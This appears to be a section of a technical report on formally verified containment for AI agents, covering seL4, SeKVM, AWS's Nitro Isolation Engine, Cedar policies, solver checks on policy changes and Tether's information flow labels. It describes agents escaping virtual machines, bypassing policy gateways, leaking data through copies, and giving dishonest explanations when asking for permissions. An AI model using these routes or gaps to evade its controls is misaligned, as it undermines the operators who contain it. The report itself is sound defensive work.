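The seL4 project says no functional-correctness defect has been found in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009. In the same period, its developers found small defects in every class of kernel code that the proofs don't cover, including boot code and code that relies on hardware assumptions. Comparing the verified and unverified code is more informative than comparing seL4 with Linux, because mostly the same people wrote both parts. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the unverified parts include the code closest to the hardware,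 which is hard to get right.

The proof linking seL4's C code to its binary exists because compilers make mistakes. The developers compile seL4 with GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. RISC-V International points out that the compiler's developers and the kernel's developers may also interpret the rules of C differently. A proof about the C code would then be correct, but the binary would still behave differently.

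Translation validation removes both risks without a proof about GCC. Separate tools take the binary that GCC produced and prove that it behaves as the refinement proof assumes the C code does. If GCC wrongly removed the ownership check from the function `give` in the previous section, the binary would return OK for a page that already has an owner. The C code would return REFUSED, so the validation would fail. Each result applies to a single binary, so a new version of the kernel or the compiler needs a new run, but the tools work automatically. For configurations with this proof, the compiler is no longer part of the TCB.

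Timing needs a separate analysis because the specification doesn't cover how long operations take. A worst-case execution time analysis calculates an upper limit on the time the kernel can spend on a request, based on the longest time each machine instruction can take. Heiser calls seL4 the only kernel with memory protection known to have a sound analysis of this kind. The original analysis was for Armv6 processors, which are now mostly obsolete, and it went out of date when Arm stopped publishing instruction times. Heiser's group has since repeated the analysis for open-source 64-bit RISC-V processors.

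### What the proof cost, and the square law

The original proof covered 8,500 lines of C. It took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, not counting the work on reusable tools. That is

200,000 / 8,500 ≈ 24 lines of proof per line of C,

and about 770 lines of C per person-year. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines, which cover more properties and more processor architectures. Heiser argues that high-assurance code costs no less to develop by traditional methods, which give no guarantee. But he also says that only a component that many systems can reuse justifies this kind of expense.

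Heiser's rule that effort grows with the square of the specification's size comes from an empirical study by Matichuk and colleagues (2015). If n is the size of the specification and c is a constant, then

effort = c·n².

Doubling the specification would therefore quadruple the effort. If specifications grow in proportion to code, a kernel of 20 million lines would need about 60 million person-years. This estimate extends the rule far beyond its data, but it shows why nobody attempts such a proof for Linux.

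Splitting the system into modules could help. In Heiser's best case, a specification of size n divides into k modules of size n/k, and people verify each one separately:

k · c·(n/k)² = c·n²/k.

Ten modules would then cost a tenth as much as a single block. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the original. Each module needs a description of what it expects from the others, for example. If the total grows by a factor g, the effort becomes

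k · c·(g·n/k)² = g²·c·n²/k.

With ten modules and 50 percent growth, the proof effort is 1.5² / 10 = 22.5 percent of the original. The reduction disappears when the growth factor g reaches the square root of the number of modules k, or about 3.2 for ten modules. The formula also leaves out the work of proving that the modules together do what the whole system should.

This argument applies only weakly to the kernel, whose functions depend so heavily on one another that there are few places to split it. It applies better to the software that runs on top of the kernel, because seL4 already keeps the parts of that software separate.

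### What is proved on each processor

Each proof applies to a configuration, meaning a processor architecture with particular hardware and build options. The table below combines the list in the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with proofs announced since. The "fast path" is optimised code that handles the most frequent calls between processes.

| Configuration | Virtual machines | Proofs complete | Proofs missing or in progress |
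|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | No | C code, security properties, binary, system initialisation | |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | C code | Security properties, binary, initialisation |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | C code, security properties | Binary; work on initialisation has started |
| 64-bit RISC-V | No | C code, security properties, binary | Fast path, initialisation |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time | No | C code | Security properties, binary, initialisation |
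| 32-bit Arm, real-time | No | Design only | C code and everything that depends on it |
| 64-bit x86 | No | C code without the fast path | Security properties, binary, initialisation |

Two of these results are recent. In March 2026, Heiser expected the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm by the middle of the year and the real-time version in 2027. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, announced the correctness proof for the real-time version on RISC-V on 29 June and the confidentiality proof on 21 August. The port of the real-time proof to 64-bit Arm is still under way.

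The real-time version, called MCS (mixed-criticality systems), can limit a task to a fixed share of processor time, such as 2 microseconds in every 10. In the agent example, this limit would keep a busy virtual machine from taking the processor time that the policy component needs.

All the proofs are for a single processor core. None of them covers the boot code, the debugging interfaces or the IOMMU. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* gives the third quarter of 2028 as the scheduled completion date for verifying a multicore version that runs a separate kernel on each core.

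64-bit Arm is the only seL4 configuration in which an agent can run in a virtual machine on a kernel with proofs of the security properties. Ryan Barry of Proofcraft explains in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that this took new proof techniques because part of a virtual processor's state sits in real processor registers and may remain there after the kernel switches to another virtual machine. A company that chose 64-bit Arm would still have to trust the compiler, since this configuration has no binary proof.

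seL4's support for virtual machines has no proof on x86, which many servers use. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a critical flaw in that support, present in the three preceding versions, that let a malicious monitor and its virtual machine together run any code with full kernel privilege. In the agent example, this flaw would defeat the design, which relies on the monitor being unable to break isolation.

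The same release fixed a flaw in verified Arm configurations with virtual machines. With precise timing, the operating system in one virtual machine could overwrite another's register value. The proofs did not rule this out because they assume that the kernel saves and restores registers correctly when it switches between threads. The developers rated the flaw as medium severity. For the next version, 17.0.0, they audited code in verified configurations that the proofs do not cover. The AI company Anthropic reported a number of the problems they fixed.

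### Deployments

In 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA invited visitors at the hacker conference DEF CON to take over a drone that ran on seL4, and nobody succeeded. Anderson's objection to attack tests also applies here. The event is better evidence that people can build a working aircraft system on seL4 than that such a system is impossible to break into.

According to Heiser, seL4 also runs in national security systems, in an aircraft-to-ground communication system from the company MEP, and in NIO's electric cars, starting with the ONVO L60 in 2024. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has worked with seL4 since 2016 and helps fund the proofs. None of the deployments Heiser lists hosts AI agents. Most are embedded systems, where the software rarely changes and the designer knows in advance what will run.

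One reason the list isn't longer is that seL4 is hard to build on. By itself it provides no files, network connections or device drivers, and Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Designing a fast and flexible system on top of it requires expertise that takes a long time to acquire. Most successful projects either worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several graduates of their university.

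### LionsOS

LionsOS, from Heiser's group at UNSW Sydney, provides the missing services as small modules. Each module runs in its own process, which seL4 isolates from the rest. The designer decides which modules a system contains and which may communicate, and this structure stays fixed while the system runs. Tools then create the necessary capabilities, so the designer doesn't handle them directly.

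The modules are small because each one does a single job for a single use. A general-purpose system like Linux needs rules for sharing memory, processor time and network bandwidth that suit every kind of user. In LionsOS, each such rule is part of the code of one short module, and a designer with different needs replaces that module. For one Ethernet controller, the LionsOS driver has 569 lines and the Linux driver has 4,775. A second-year student wrote the LionsOS one. If specification size follows code size, the square law makes the Linux driver about 70 times as expensive to verify:

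(4,775 / 569)² ≈ 70.

Rewriting every driver would be impractical, so LionsOS can also run an unmodified Linux driver in its own virtual machine. Heiser advises against this for safety-critical devices, because all the Linux code in that virtual machine becomes part of the device's TCB. Drivers run this way are also somewhat slower.

LionsOS already runs the seL4 Foundation's website, and Heiser expects its verification to be complete in 2027. The group is also developing Pancake, a programming language designed to make drivers easier to verify. Drivers written in ordinary C can also be verified. At the 2026 seL4 Summit, Michal Podhradsky of Galois described verifying an existing Ethernet driver on a tight schedule and budget. For the proof, his team replaced the seL4 system calls with simple stand-ins. Connecting such proofs to the kernel's proofs requires exact statements of what each system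 call does for the calling program. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison reports that his group has almost finished the first of these statements.

A fixed structure suits a car or a payment terminal better than a service that creates a new sandbox for every agent task. Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney has built a prototype called Carrels that adds containers to LionsOS. Operators can start, remove and move them while the system runs. Zhu reports low overhead, but the results are preliminary.

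Such a service would also need many processor cores. The existing multicore version of seL4 has no proof, and it uses a single lock for the whole kernel. In Zhu's measurements, the lock can add around 50 percent overhead to critical operations. Running a separate kernel on each core avoids that overhead, and the roadmap schedules verification of this design for 2028.

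## Verified hypervisors in cloud computing

Cloud companies often run several customers' virtual machines on one server, so an agent hosted there shares a processor and memory with other customers' software. In November 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched Nitro Sandboxes, which run each participating container in its own Firecracker virtual machine with a separate kernel, according to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026). Vaughan-Nichols (2026) argues in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security* that the rise of AI agents has made such protection more important.

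If an agent takes over the kernel inside its virtual machine, the hypervisor has to isolate it from other virtual machines on the same server. seL4's proofs cover a single processor core, but server processors have many (AWS's Graviton5 has 192). Two projects have verified the part of a hypervisor that isolates virtual machines on multicore processors. Researchers at Columbia University built SeKVM in 2021 by splitting that part off from the Linux hypervisor KVM. AWS wrote the Nitro Isolation Engine from scratch and made it generally available in its cloud in June 2026.

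### Second-stage address translation

A program refers to memory by virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses using a page table. In a virtual machine, the processor translates twice. The guest kernel (the kernel inside the virtual machine) maintains the first-stage table, which maps virtual addresses to guest-physical addresses. These look like physical addresses from inside the machine. The hypervisor maintains the second-stage table, which maps guest-physical addresses to actual physical addresses. The page tables in the earlier `give` example were second-stage tables.

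Suppose an agent's program reads virtual page 5. The guest's table translates this to guest page 12, and the hypervisor's table translates guest page 12 to physical page 9,071. In another virtual machine, guest page 12 might map to physical page 340. An agent that controls the guest kernel can write any number into the guest's table, including 340, but the processor will treat it as guest page 340 and look it up in the hypervisor's table. If there is no entry for it, the processor stops the access and hands control to the hypervisor. Isolation between virtual machines therefore doesn't depend on the guest kernel.

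Translating twice is slow. If both tables are trees with four levels, each of the four reads in the guest's table needs a second-stage translation of its own, and so does the final result:

4 × (4 + 1) + 4 = 24 memory reads for one address.

Each core avoids most of this work by keeping recent translations in a small store called a translation lookaside buffer (TLB). An entry can stay in the TLB after the hypervisor changes the table it came from, so a proof must cover the TLB as well as the tables.

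### How SeKVM divides KVM

KVM and the Linux kernel around it have more than 2 million lines of code, and an attacker who finds a flaw there may gain access to every virtual machine on the server. *Formally Verified Memory Protection for a Commodity Multiprocessor Hypervisor* (Li, Li et al., 2021) describes splitting this code into a small core, KCore, and a large remainder, KServ. KCore runs at the processor's hypervisor privilege level. KServ, which includes the whole host Linux kernel, runs one level lower and has its own second-stage page table, so Linux's memory access is controlled in the same way as a guest's.

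KServ still schedules processor time, chooses which memory to allocate, and operates the devices. KCore manages the second-stage page tables and the switches between machines. Free memory starts in KServ's table. When a virtual machine needs a page, KServ selects one. KCore checks the choice, removes the page from KServ's table, and adds it to the virtual machine's. Whenever a virtual machine stops running, KCore moves its register contents into private memory before KServ takes over, so neither the host nor the next machine can read them. KCore also checks the signature on each virtual machine's boot image, using an already verified cryptographic library.

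KCore uses the SMMU, Arm's version of the IOMMU, to keep network cards and disks out of a virtual machine's memory. The drivers stay in KServ, but they can change the SMMU's own page tables only through KCore. Before KCore gives a page to a virtual machine, it also checks that no device belonging to KServ or another virtual machine can reach that page.

This split doesn't protect everything an agent's virtual machine does. Network traffic passes through KServ, so the virtual machine has to encrypt its data to keep a compromised host from reading it. KServ also decides when each virtual machine runs, so a compromised KServ could stop running one. The theorems cover confidentiality and integrity but not availability, which depends on the unverified code.

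### Stale translations and stale caches

Li and colleagues object that earlier verified systems, including seL4, were verified for simpler hardware than a cloud server's. Most proofs covered a single core, and none modelled multi-level page tables shared between cores, TLBs that hold entries for several virtual machines, or caches that delay writing to main memory. Their hardware model includes all of these, as well as the SMMU. Because software can't predict when a processor will discard a cached entry, the model lets this happen at random before any memory access, and the proof must hold in every case.

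Because of the TLB, KCore has to follow a fixed order when it transfers a page from the host to a virtual machine. It removes the page from the host's page table, flushes the old translation from the TLBs, and then adds the page to the virtual machine's table. If KCore flushed first, another core could reload the old translation from the host's table before KCore removed it.

| Order | Step | Who can reach the page through the tables | Who may reach it through a TLB |
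|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Start | Host | Host |
| | Remove from host's table | Nobody | Host |
| | Flush | Nobody | Nobody |
| | Add to machine's table | Virtual machine | Virtual machine |
| Wrong | Start | Host | Host |
| | Flush | Host | Host |
| | Remove from host's table | Nobody | Host |
| | Add to machine's table | Virtual machine | Host and virtual machine |

The proof compares the last two columns after merging repeated entries. In the correct order, both columns become host, nobody, virtual machine. In the wrong order, the TLB column becomes host, then host and virtual machine together, so the proof fails. At that point the host can still read a page that now holds the agent's data.

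Caches create a similar problem for erased pages. When KCore fills a page with zeros after its owner gives it up, the zeros may stay in the processor's cache for a while, with the old data still in main memory. On Arm, memory accesses go through the cache only if both the first-stage and the second-stage table allow it. The new owner controls its first-stage table, so it can turn off caching for the page and read the previous owner's data straight from main memory. KCore must therefore flush the zeros to main memory before it reassigns the page. If the proof's model omitted caches, KCore could be verified without this step.

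Every proof would be harder if it had to deal with all this hardware, so Li and colleagues limit the hardware details to the lowest of KCore's 34 layers. Once they have proved at one layer that KCore handles the TLBs correctly, the proofs for the layers above can use a simpler machine without TLBs. From the start, however, the model assumes that writes to memory take effect in program order, although Arm processors can reorder them. Li and colleagues say they have proved that KCore's locks prevent any visible reordering, but their paper does not contain that proof.

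### The cost of SeKVM

KCore's 3,800 lines are about 0.2 percent of the 2 million lines. Verifying KCore alone is enough because Li and colleagues prove confidentiality and integrity for every possible KServ, including one that an attacker has rewritten. The work took two person-years, or one person-year per 1,900 lines. At that rate, verifying all 2 million lines would take more than 1,000 person-years, and far more under Heiser's square law. The team verified versions of KVM from Linux 4.18 and 5.4, and because of the layers, only changed modules needed new proofs.

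Li and colleagues report only modest overhead compared with unmodified KVM on real application workloads, and similar performance as the number of virtual machines grows. The design suggests two sources of overhead. When a virtual machine needs the host, the processor must pass through KCore in each direction, switching registers each time. Linux itself also incurs the overhead of second-stage translation. The slowdown should be small for programs that mostly compute and larger for those that constantly use the network or disk.

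SeKVM, a research prototype, showed that a hypervisor already in use can be reorganised around a verified core while still using ordinary Linux drivers and running unmodified guest systems. AWS divided a commercial product in the same way.

### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS has used its own Nitro Hypervisor since 2017. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, listed it among the things a customer had to trust: "we must assume it behaves correctly and not maliciously". According to Amazon Science, a proof would have been difficult because the hypervisor contained device drivers, business logic and AWS-specific features as well as the code that enforced isolation, and because nobody had designed it for verification.

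AWS therefore moved the isolation into a new component beneath the hypervisor. Amazon Science calls this component a separation kernel, a term the computer scientist John Rushby coined in 1981 for a minimal component that divides a system into isolated compartments. A separation kernel does not decide how many compartments there are or what resources each receives. On a Graviton5 server, the Nitro Hypervisor still makes those decisions, schedules virtual machines and moves them, but it no longer has direct access to their memory or registers.

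The engine is active on every Graviton5 instance, and customers cannot turn it off. Techzine's *AWS Graviton5 available via M9g and M9gd instances* reports that AWS offered the first of these instances in four regions in the United States and Europe, and that it also promotes the processor for agents.

### One request for memory

A request to the hypervisor or, here, from the hypervisor to the engine beneath it is called a hypercall. Suppose AWS starts a virtual machine for an agent, and the machine needs another page of memory:

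1. The Nitro Hypervisor chooses a physical page and the guest-physical address where it should appear. A flaw or an attacker might make it choose a page that another customer is using.
2. The hypervisor cannot write to the second-stage table, so it makes a hypercall that names the virtual machine, the page and the address. The processor switches to the engine.
3. The engine checks that the virtual machine exists, that the address is available, and that the page is free.
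4. If a check fails, the engine returns an error and leaves the tables as they were.
5. Otherwise, the engine makes sure that no earlier customer's data remains on the page, writes the new entry into the second-stage table, and returns control to the hypervisor.

In the general pattern Amazon Science describes, the hypervisor sends requests to the engine, which checks each one before acting, and the system always erases guest memory before reuse. The individual checks in step 3 are inferred from the isolation properties, which would fail without those checks. `give_unchecked` left out the last one.

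### From Rust to Isabelle

The engine is written in μRust ("micro Rust"), a restricted form of Rust that omits features that are hard to reason about, such as dynamic dispatch, where a program decides only at run time which version of a function to call. AutoCorrode, a library that AWS released as open source in 2025, defines the meaning of each μRust construct in Isabelle/HOL directly as a formula of higher-order logic, so Isabelle can treat a μRust program as a mathematical object. The library also includes a separation logic and tools that automate weakest-precondition proofs.

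Each verified function has a contract for total correctness, so a single proof establishes four of the properties AWS claims for it: functional correctness, termination, memory safety and the absence of run-time errors.

Confidentiality and integrity need a separate proof. AWS wrote a more abstract description in which each hypercall is a single step, and connected it to the contracts by refinement. It then proved that the abstract description satisfies integrity and, apart from permitted disclosures, confidentiality.

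Treating a hypercall as one step is risky on a processor with 192 cores, because a second core might read an intermediate state, as in Li and colleagues' faulty page-table function. AWS used Iris and Verus to verify the engine's locks and the barriers at which cores wait for each other. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) presents the engine's key components as one of Amazon's uses of Verus. But correct locks alone do not prevent the memory hardware from reading intermediate states. In June 2026, Amazon Science deferred to future articles its explanation of how the proofs handle concurrent code.

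Part of the evidence that the running engine matches the model comes from tests. According to Amazon's article on Isabelle/HOL, the company's engineers generated executable code from the specifications and used it to test whether the system conformed to them. Saidi also lists the correctness of the Rust compiler and the hardware as assumptions, and refers to an AWS white paper for details.

### Which operations have a proof

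When Mulligan announced the engine in December 2025, he wrote that AWS had proved functional correctness "for all operations". A conference abstract from 2026 by Chong, Dockins and colleagues, *Nitro Isolation Engine: Formally Verifying a Production Hypervisor*, uses the same phrase and then sets out the current coverage, which is narrower:

- the core hypercalls for managing virtual machines
- power management for guests, such as switching a virtual processor on
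- various utility hypercalls
- part of the handling of aborts, which occur when, for example, a virtual machine tries to use an address that its tables do not permit

The remaining work includes verifying the management of PCI devices (such as network cards) and the virtual interrupt controller, through which a guest receives signals from devices. Saidi's account from June 2026 agrees with this list. He says the verification covers the hypercalls for bringing up, running and tearing down a virtual machine, and that AWS will extend it to all the major components of the engine that affect security. The phrase "all operations" is therefore best read as all the operations AWS had verified so far.

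Over the same period, the models and proofs grew by 27 percent, from about 260,000 lines to 330,000. This figure doesn't measure growth in coverage, because much of the text describes the processor, the Rust code and the desired properties, and a proof can become longer without covering a new operation.

The missing parts bear closely on the engine's main purpose. Saidi lists devices among the things the engine controls access to. A device that can reach the wrong memory bypasses the second-stage tables, so a flaw in the engine's device management could expose one customer's data to another even if every memory hypercall were correct. SeKVM's proof, by contrast, covers the SMMU's tables.

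Unverified operations can also weaken the results for verified ones, because the proofs assume that earlier operations left the system in a suitable state. If an unverified operation recorded the same page in two tables, the next verified hypercall would start from a state that its contract excludes. Saidi therefore states the guarantee only for sequences of events "covered by the verification". A real server also runs device and interrupt operations. AWS tests these, and Rust's compiler rules out many memory errors in them, but they lack the proof that covers the rest of the engine.

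Li and colleagues exclude timing leaks from SeKVM's guarantees, so these leaks need other defences. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes one defence for rented machines with fixed performance, which is to give each machine its own cores and memory so that other machines on the same hardware have less to observe. A machine with 16 virtual processors, for example, gets eight whole cores with two threads each.

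The Isabelle proofs also do not cover Firecracker. This affects customers who run many agents on one rented machine. Nitro Sandboxes allow this, with up to five sandboxes per virtual processor, according to InfoQ. The engine separates the rented machine from other customers' machines, but isolating the agents from each other also depends on Firecracker.

### What an outsider can check

Saidi wrote in June 2026 that AWS plans to let third parties independently inspect the engine's source code and proofs. By November 2026, AWS did not appear to have published terms for this, and no third party appeared to have reported a completed inspection. How useful an inspection is will depend on the terms, because reviewers would need the definitions as well as the proofs, permission to publish what they find, and access to later versions.

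Some material is already public. Anyone can examine AutoCorrode for errors in its definition of μRust or in its logic. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) describes the white paper as "open for public review". Members of the project taught a tutorial at the programming-language conference PLDI in 2026, with two hours of exercises using examples from the engine, including one on confidentiality. Wilson also cites a review by the security company NCC Group, which affirmed AWS's security claims for the Nitro System. But that review covered the system's architecture and dates from 2023, before AWS announced the engine.

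| Task for an outsider | seL4 | Nitro Isolation Engine |
|---|---|---|
| Read the source code | Possible | Depends on AWS granting access |
| Rerun the proofs | Possible | Depends on AWS granting access |
| Examine the proof tools | Possible | Possible for Isabelle and AutoCorrode |
| Find out which parts lack a proof | From the proofs and a public list | From AWS's descriptions |
| Know which version is running | Possible on one's own hardware | Requires trust in AWS |

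Inspectors could easily rerun the proofs, since a laptop was enough for an earlier version. They would need to examine the definition of a permitted disclosure more closely, because the confidentiality theorem is only as strong as that definition. Any researcher can check seL4's definitions for mistakes without asking its developers.

Commercial hypervisors can have public code and proofs. NOVA, a small hypervisor from the company BlueRock, has public source code, and its developers keep the specification and proofs in a separate public branch of the repository, as Help Net Security's *NOVA microhypervisor brings AMD DMA isolation to shared AI infrastructure* (2026) reports. The project is still experimental. A public proof may cover less than a private one, but outsiders can check how much it covers.

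Even full publication would not solve the problem in the last row of the table for a cloud customer. AWS offers attestation, in which hardware signs evidence of the software a machine has loaded, and Wilson presents it as a way for customers to validate the software on their instances. To connect a published proof to the server that hosts an agent, a customer would also need evidence about the engine running beneath the instance and a way to confirm that AWS had compiled that engine from the verified source.

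## Verified policy checks on what an agent does

The kernels and hypervisors in the previous sections isolate an agent's virtual machine, but Red Hat's test confirmed that isolation alone does not prevent misuse of permitted channels. An agent needs some access to be useful, usually to certain files, a few network destinations and one or two accounts, so a policy engine has to allow or deny each request as it arrives.

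Anyone who relies on such a check relies on three claims, each of which can be false while the other two are true:

| Claim | How it could fail in the upload example | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The engine decides as the rules require | The engine misreads a correct rule and allows the upload | Proofs about a model of the engine, and tests of the real one |
| The rules have the property that people want | The engine applies the rules exactly, but they contain a gap | A solver query or a proof about this particular policy |
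| The decision takes effect | The agent reaches the network by a route that bypasses the engine, or the engine receives a wrong description of the command | Isolation, plus proofs or tests of the layer that carries out actions |

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, put enforcement in mathematical form. They model the AI as an unconstrained source of actions, and require of the software around it that

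for every state s and every action a that the AI can output: if the software carries out a in s, the policy allows a in s.

Because the theorem applies to every possible output, it holds regardless of the model's training or goals and remains valid if the model is replaced. However, it covers only the listed actions, so if the agent can reach the network in a way that the list leaves out, the theorem does not apply to that access.

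Commercial systems enforce policy decisions at a single point that tool calls pass through. In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, a gateway blocks every tool call unless a policy permits it. AWS says this applies to all tool traffic routed through the gateway. An agent with a command line and an open network connection could bypass the gateway, so the isolation described earlier has to block other routes.

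### Cedar: a proved model and a tested program

AgentCore's policies are written in Cedar, an open-source language from AWS. Each Cedar rule either permits or forbids something, and names who may do what to which resource under what conditions. Sistla and colleagues wrote a policy of this kind for the upload example:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"a", action == Action::"Upload", resource)
when { resource.host == "api.github.com" &&
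       resource.path == "scratch/report.txt" };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"Upload", resource)
when { resource.path like "data/*" };
```

Cedar allows a request if it matches at least one permit rule and no forbid rule. Uploading the report matches only the permit rule, so Cedar allows it. Uploading a file from the data directory matches the forbid rule, and uploading any other file matches neither rule, so Cedar denies both.

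If a rule causes an error, for example because it refers to an attribute that the resource doesn't have, Cedar ignores that rule. This is safe for a permit rule, but a forbid rule with a misspelt attribute stops forbidding anything, and no one may notice. Cedar therefore has a validator, which checks rules against a description of the application's data before anyone uses them.

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe how AWS checks the engine. They wrote a simple executable model of it in the proof assistant Lean, in 1,673 lines, and proved these properties in another 5,714:

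- A satisfied forbid rule always leads to a denial.
- Without a satisfied permit rule, the answer is a denial, so every allowed request has a permit rule behind it.
- The order of the rules, and any duplicates, make no difference.
- When the engine considers only the rules that could apply to a request, it reaches the same decision as with all of them.
- A rule that passes the validator never causes a type error, as long as the request fits the description of the data.
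- Every function in the model finishes.

AWS runs a separate program, written in 15,693 lines of Rust. Disselkoen and colleagues decided against verifying it directly because the tools of the time could not handle much of Rust's standard library. The later Nitro proofs avoid this problem by using a restricted form of Rust. Disselkoen and colleagues instead compare the program with the model by differential random testing. A generator produces a policy, some data and a request, both versions compute an answer, and any disagreement reveals a bug in one of them. Each kind of test runs for six hours a day, and most process millions of inputs.

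A randomly generated rule that refers to nonexistent attributes tests only the error-handling code, so the generator first creates a description of the data and then creates rules that fit it. Even then, 35.5 percent of the conditions it produced in a typical run were just "true" or "false". An additional generator reduced that share to 9.7 percent.

| Method | Subject | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
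| Proof in Lean | Design of the validator | 4 |
| Random comparison of Rust and Lean | Authorization decisions | 6 |
| Random comparison of Rust and Lean | Validator | 4 |
| Printing a random policy and reading it back | Rust parser and formatter | 8 |
| Running random policies that the validator accepted | Rust validator | 3 |

Ten of the 21 bugs found by testing were mismatches between the Rust program and the Lean model. In one, the program accepted network addresses with numbers in base 8 and the model rejected them. An outside package caused this mismatch, and AWS replaced it with its own code. In another, the error was in the model, which rejected a valid address. The program and the model also measured the length of a text differently, so the team removed length measurement from the language.

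One of the four bugs found by proof could make a validator run forever. Random tests missed it because the inputs that trigger it are extremely rare. It is one of nine bugs that Disselkoen and colleagues list as missed by their tests. Three needed inputs that the generators failed to produce, three involved malformed input, a kind the generators never produced, and three were in functions that no test called. One of the nine was a mistake in the Rust version of the `in` operator, which checks, for example, whether a user belongs to a group. The program made wrong decisions until someone found that mistake by other means, even though the model had a proof and the program passed its tests.

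### Asking a solver about a policy

Even a perfect engine will apply a bad policy. Cedar's designers kept the language simple enough to translate exactly into logical formulas, so an SMT solver can check properties of a policy for all requests at once. For example, it can check that a reorganised set of rules still grants the same permissions (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024, *Cedar*).

Small edits can change a rule's meaning in ways that are hard to see. In August 2026, Google released a verifier for CEL, a language for short policy conditions. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) starts from a condition that allows ports 80 and 443 in production, and imagines an agent tidying it up. Suppose the agent turns

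(is_prod && port == 80) || (is_prod && port == 443)

into

is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443.

The "and" binds more tightly than the "or", so the new version allows port 443 everywhere. A test with production settings would pass, but a solver checking whether the two versions are equivalent would return a counterexample with port 443 and is_prod false.

The same technique can control how an agent gains new permissions. OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime for agents, allows or refuses requests based on their program, destination, method and path, according to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* documents an interface through which an agent can propose a new rule after a refusal and wait for approval. The reviewer may find the rule hard to read, and the agent's explanation may be wrong or dishonest. OpenShell's developers therefore want to use a prover to identify, independently of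 that explanation, what access the change grants, such as letting a program use a new method on a service where it already has credentials.

To find out whether any request is allowed by the new policy but not the old, one writes

∃x: new(x) ∧ ¬old(x),

where x stands for a whole request. OpenShell's *Maximum Policy Envelope Spike* uses this formula to compare a proposed policy with the broadest one that a security team has approved. The solver Z3 looks for a program, host, port, network layer, method and path that together make the formula true. If it finds them, they form a request that the proposal would newly allow. If it shows that none exist, the proposal stays within the approved limits.

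Three rules are enough to see how this works. The old policy consists of A and B, and the new one of A and C:

- A: curl may send GET requests to api.github.com on port 443, at any path.
- B: curl may send POST requests to api.github.com on port 443, at paths that start with "/reports/".
- C: curl may send POST requests to api.github.com on port 443, at paths that start with "/repo".

The query becomes

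∃x: (A(x) ∨ C(x)) ∧ ¬A(x) ∧ ¬B(x).

A solver can settle it without guessing:

1. A(x) must be false, so the first bracket is true only if C(x) is true.
2. C(x) fixes the program as curl, the host as api.github.com, the port as 443 and the method as POST. The path must start with "/repo".
3. A(x) is then false as required, because the method is not GET.
4. The program, host, port and method all match B, so B(x) is false only if the path does not start with "/reports/".
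5. What remains is a question about text: is there a path that starts with "/repo" but not with "/reports/"? There is, for example "/repos".

The counterexample is a POST request from curl to "/repos", the part of GitHub's interface that deals with code repositories. A reviewer who thought C was a harmless abbreviation would see the difference. If C had required "/reports/2026/" instead, step 5 would need a path that starts with "/reports/2026/" but not with "/reports/". No such path exists, and since every earlier step was forced, no request satisfies the formula. Z3 works in much the same way. It chooses which parts of the formula to treat as true, and passes the remaining questions about text or numbers to specialised procedures.

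The answer is only as good as the translation of the policies into formulas. OpenShell's developers had not yet modelled deny rules, query parameters, address ranges or the tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, and the check refuses policies that use them. Refusing is the right choice. If the translation skipped a deny rule in the approved policy, old(x) would be true of too many requests, and the solver could miss real expansions. (Skipping one in the proposal would only cause false alarms.)

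OpenShell's developers described this check as a feasibility study, not yet a production gate. They also noted that a proposal can stay within the approved limits and still be too broad, for example if it opens every path on a server after one exact request was refused. This can happen because containment compares two policies and does not measure what the agent needs.

### Information flow control in Tether

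All these queries consider each request in isolation, so they can't distinguish the two uploads in the upload example, which are the same command. Sistla and colleagues show that their Cedar policy and an OpenShell policy for the example would each allow both uploads. To distinguish the uploads, the engine has to keep track of what happened between them.

Information flow control does this by labelling data by sensitivity and restricting where labelled data, and data derived from it, may go. Tether, which Sistla and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in November 2026, uses four confidentiality labels:

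Public ⊑ Internal ⊑ Sensitive ⊑ Secret.

Here a ⊑ b means that b is at least as restrictive as a, and a ⊔ b is the more restrictive of the two. A second label, Trusted or Untrusted, records whether data came from a reliable source, and follows the same rules.

Tether's security state has three parts, ⟨T, P, σ⟩. T is the label of the agent's context, meaning everything the model has seen so far. P is the agent's privilege, either User or Admin. σ(r) is the label of resource r, which may be a file or a network address. (Tether also labels attributes such as a file's size, which the rules below leave out.) Each permitted action updates the state:

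```
read(r):      T := T ⊔ σ(r)
write(r):     σ(r) := σ(r) ⊔ T
copy(s, d):   σ(d) := σ(s) ⊔ loc(d)
```

Reading a file can only raise the label of the context, and writing to a file can only raise the label of that file, since the new text may draw on any earlier input to the model. A copy replaces the old contents, so the destination takes the label of the source, combined with loc(d), the label of the directory that contains it. A copy does not change T because the data never passes through the model.

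In the example, the inventory starts as Sensitive, everything else is Public, and a rule allows upload(s, d) only if σ(s) ⊑ Public:

| Step | Label of the report before | Decision | Label of the report after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

Even if the agent first copied the inventory through ten temporary files, each copy would carry the label, and the same rule would still stop the upload.

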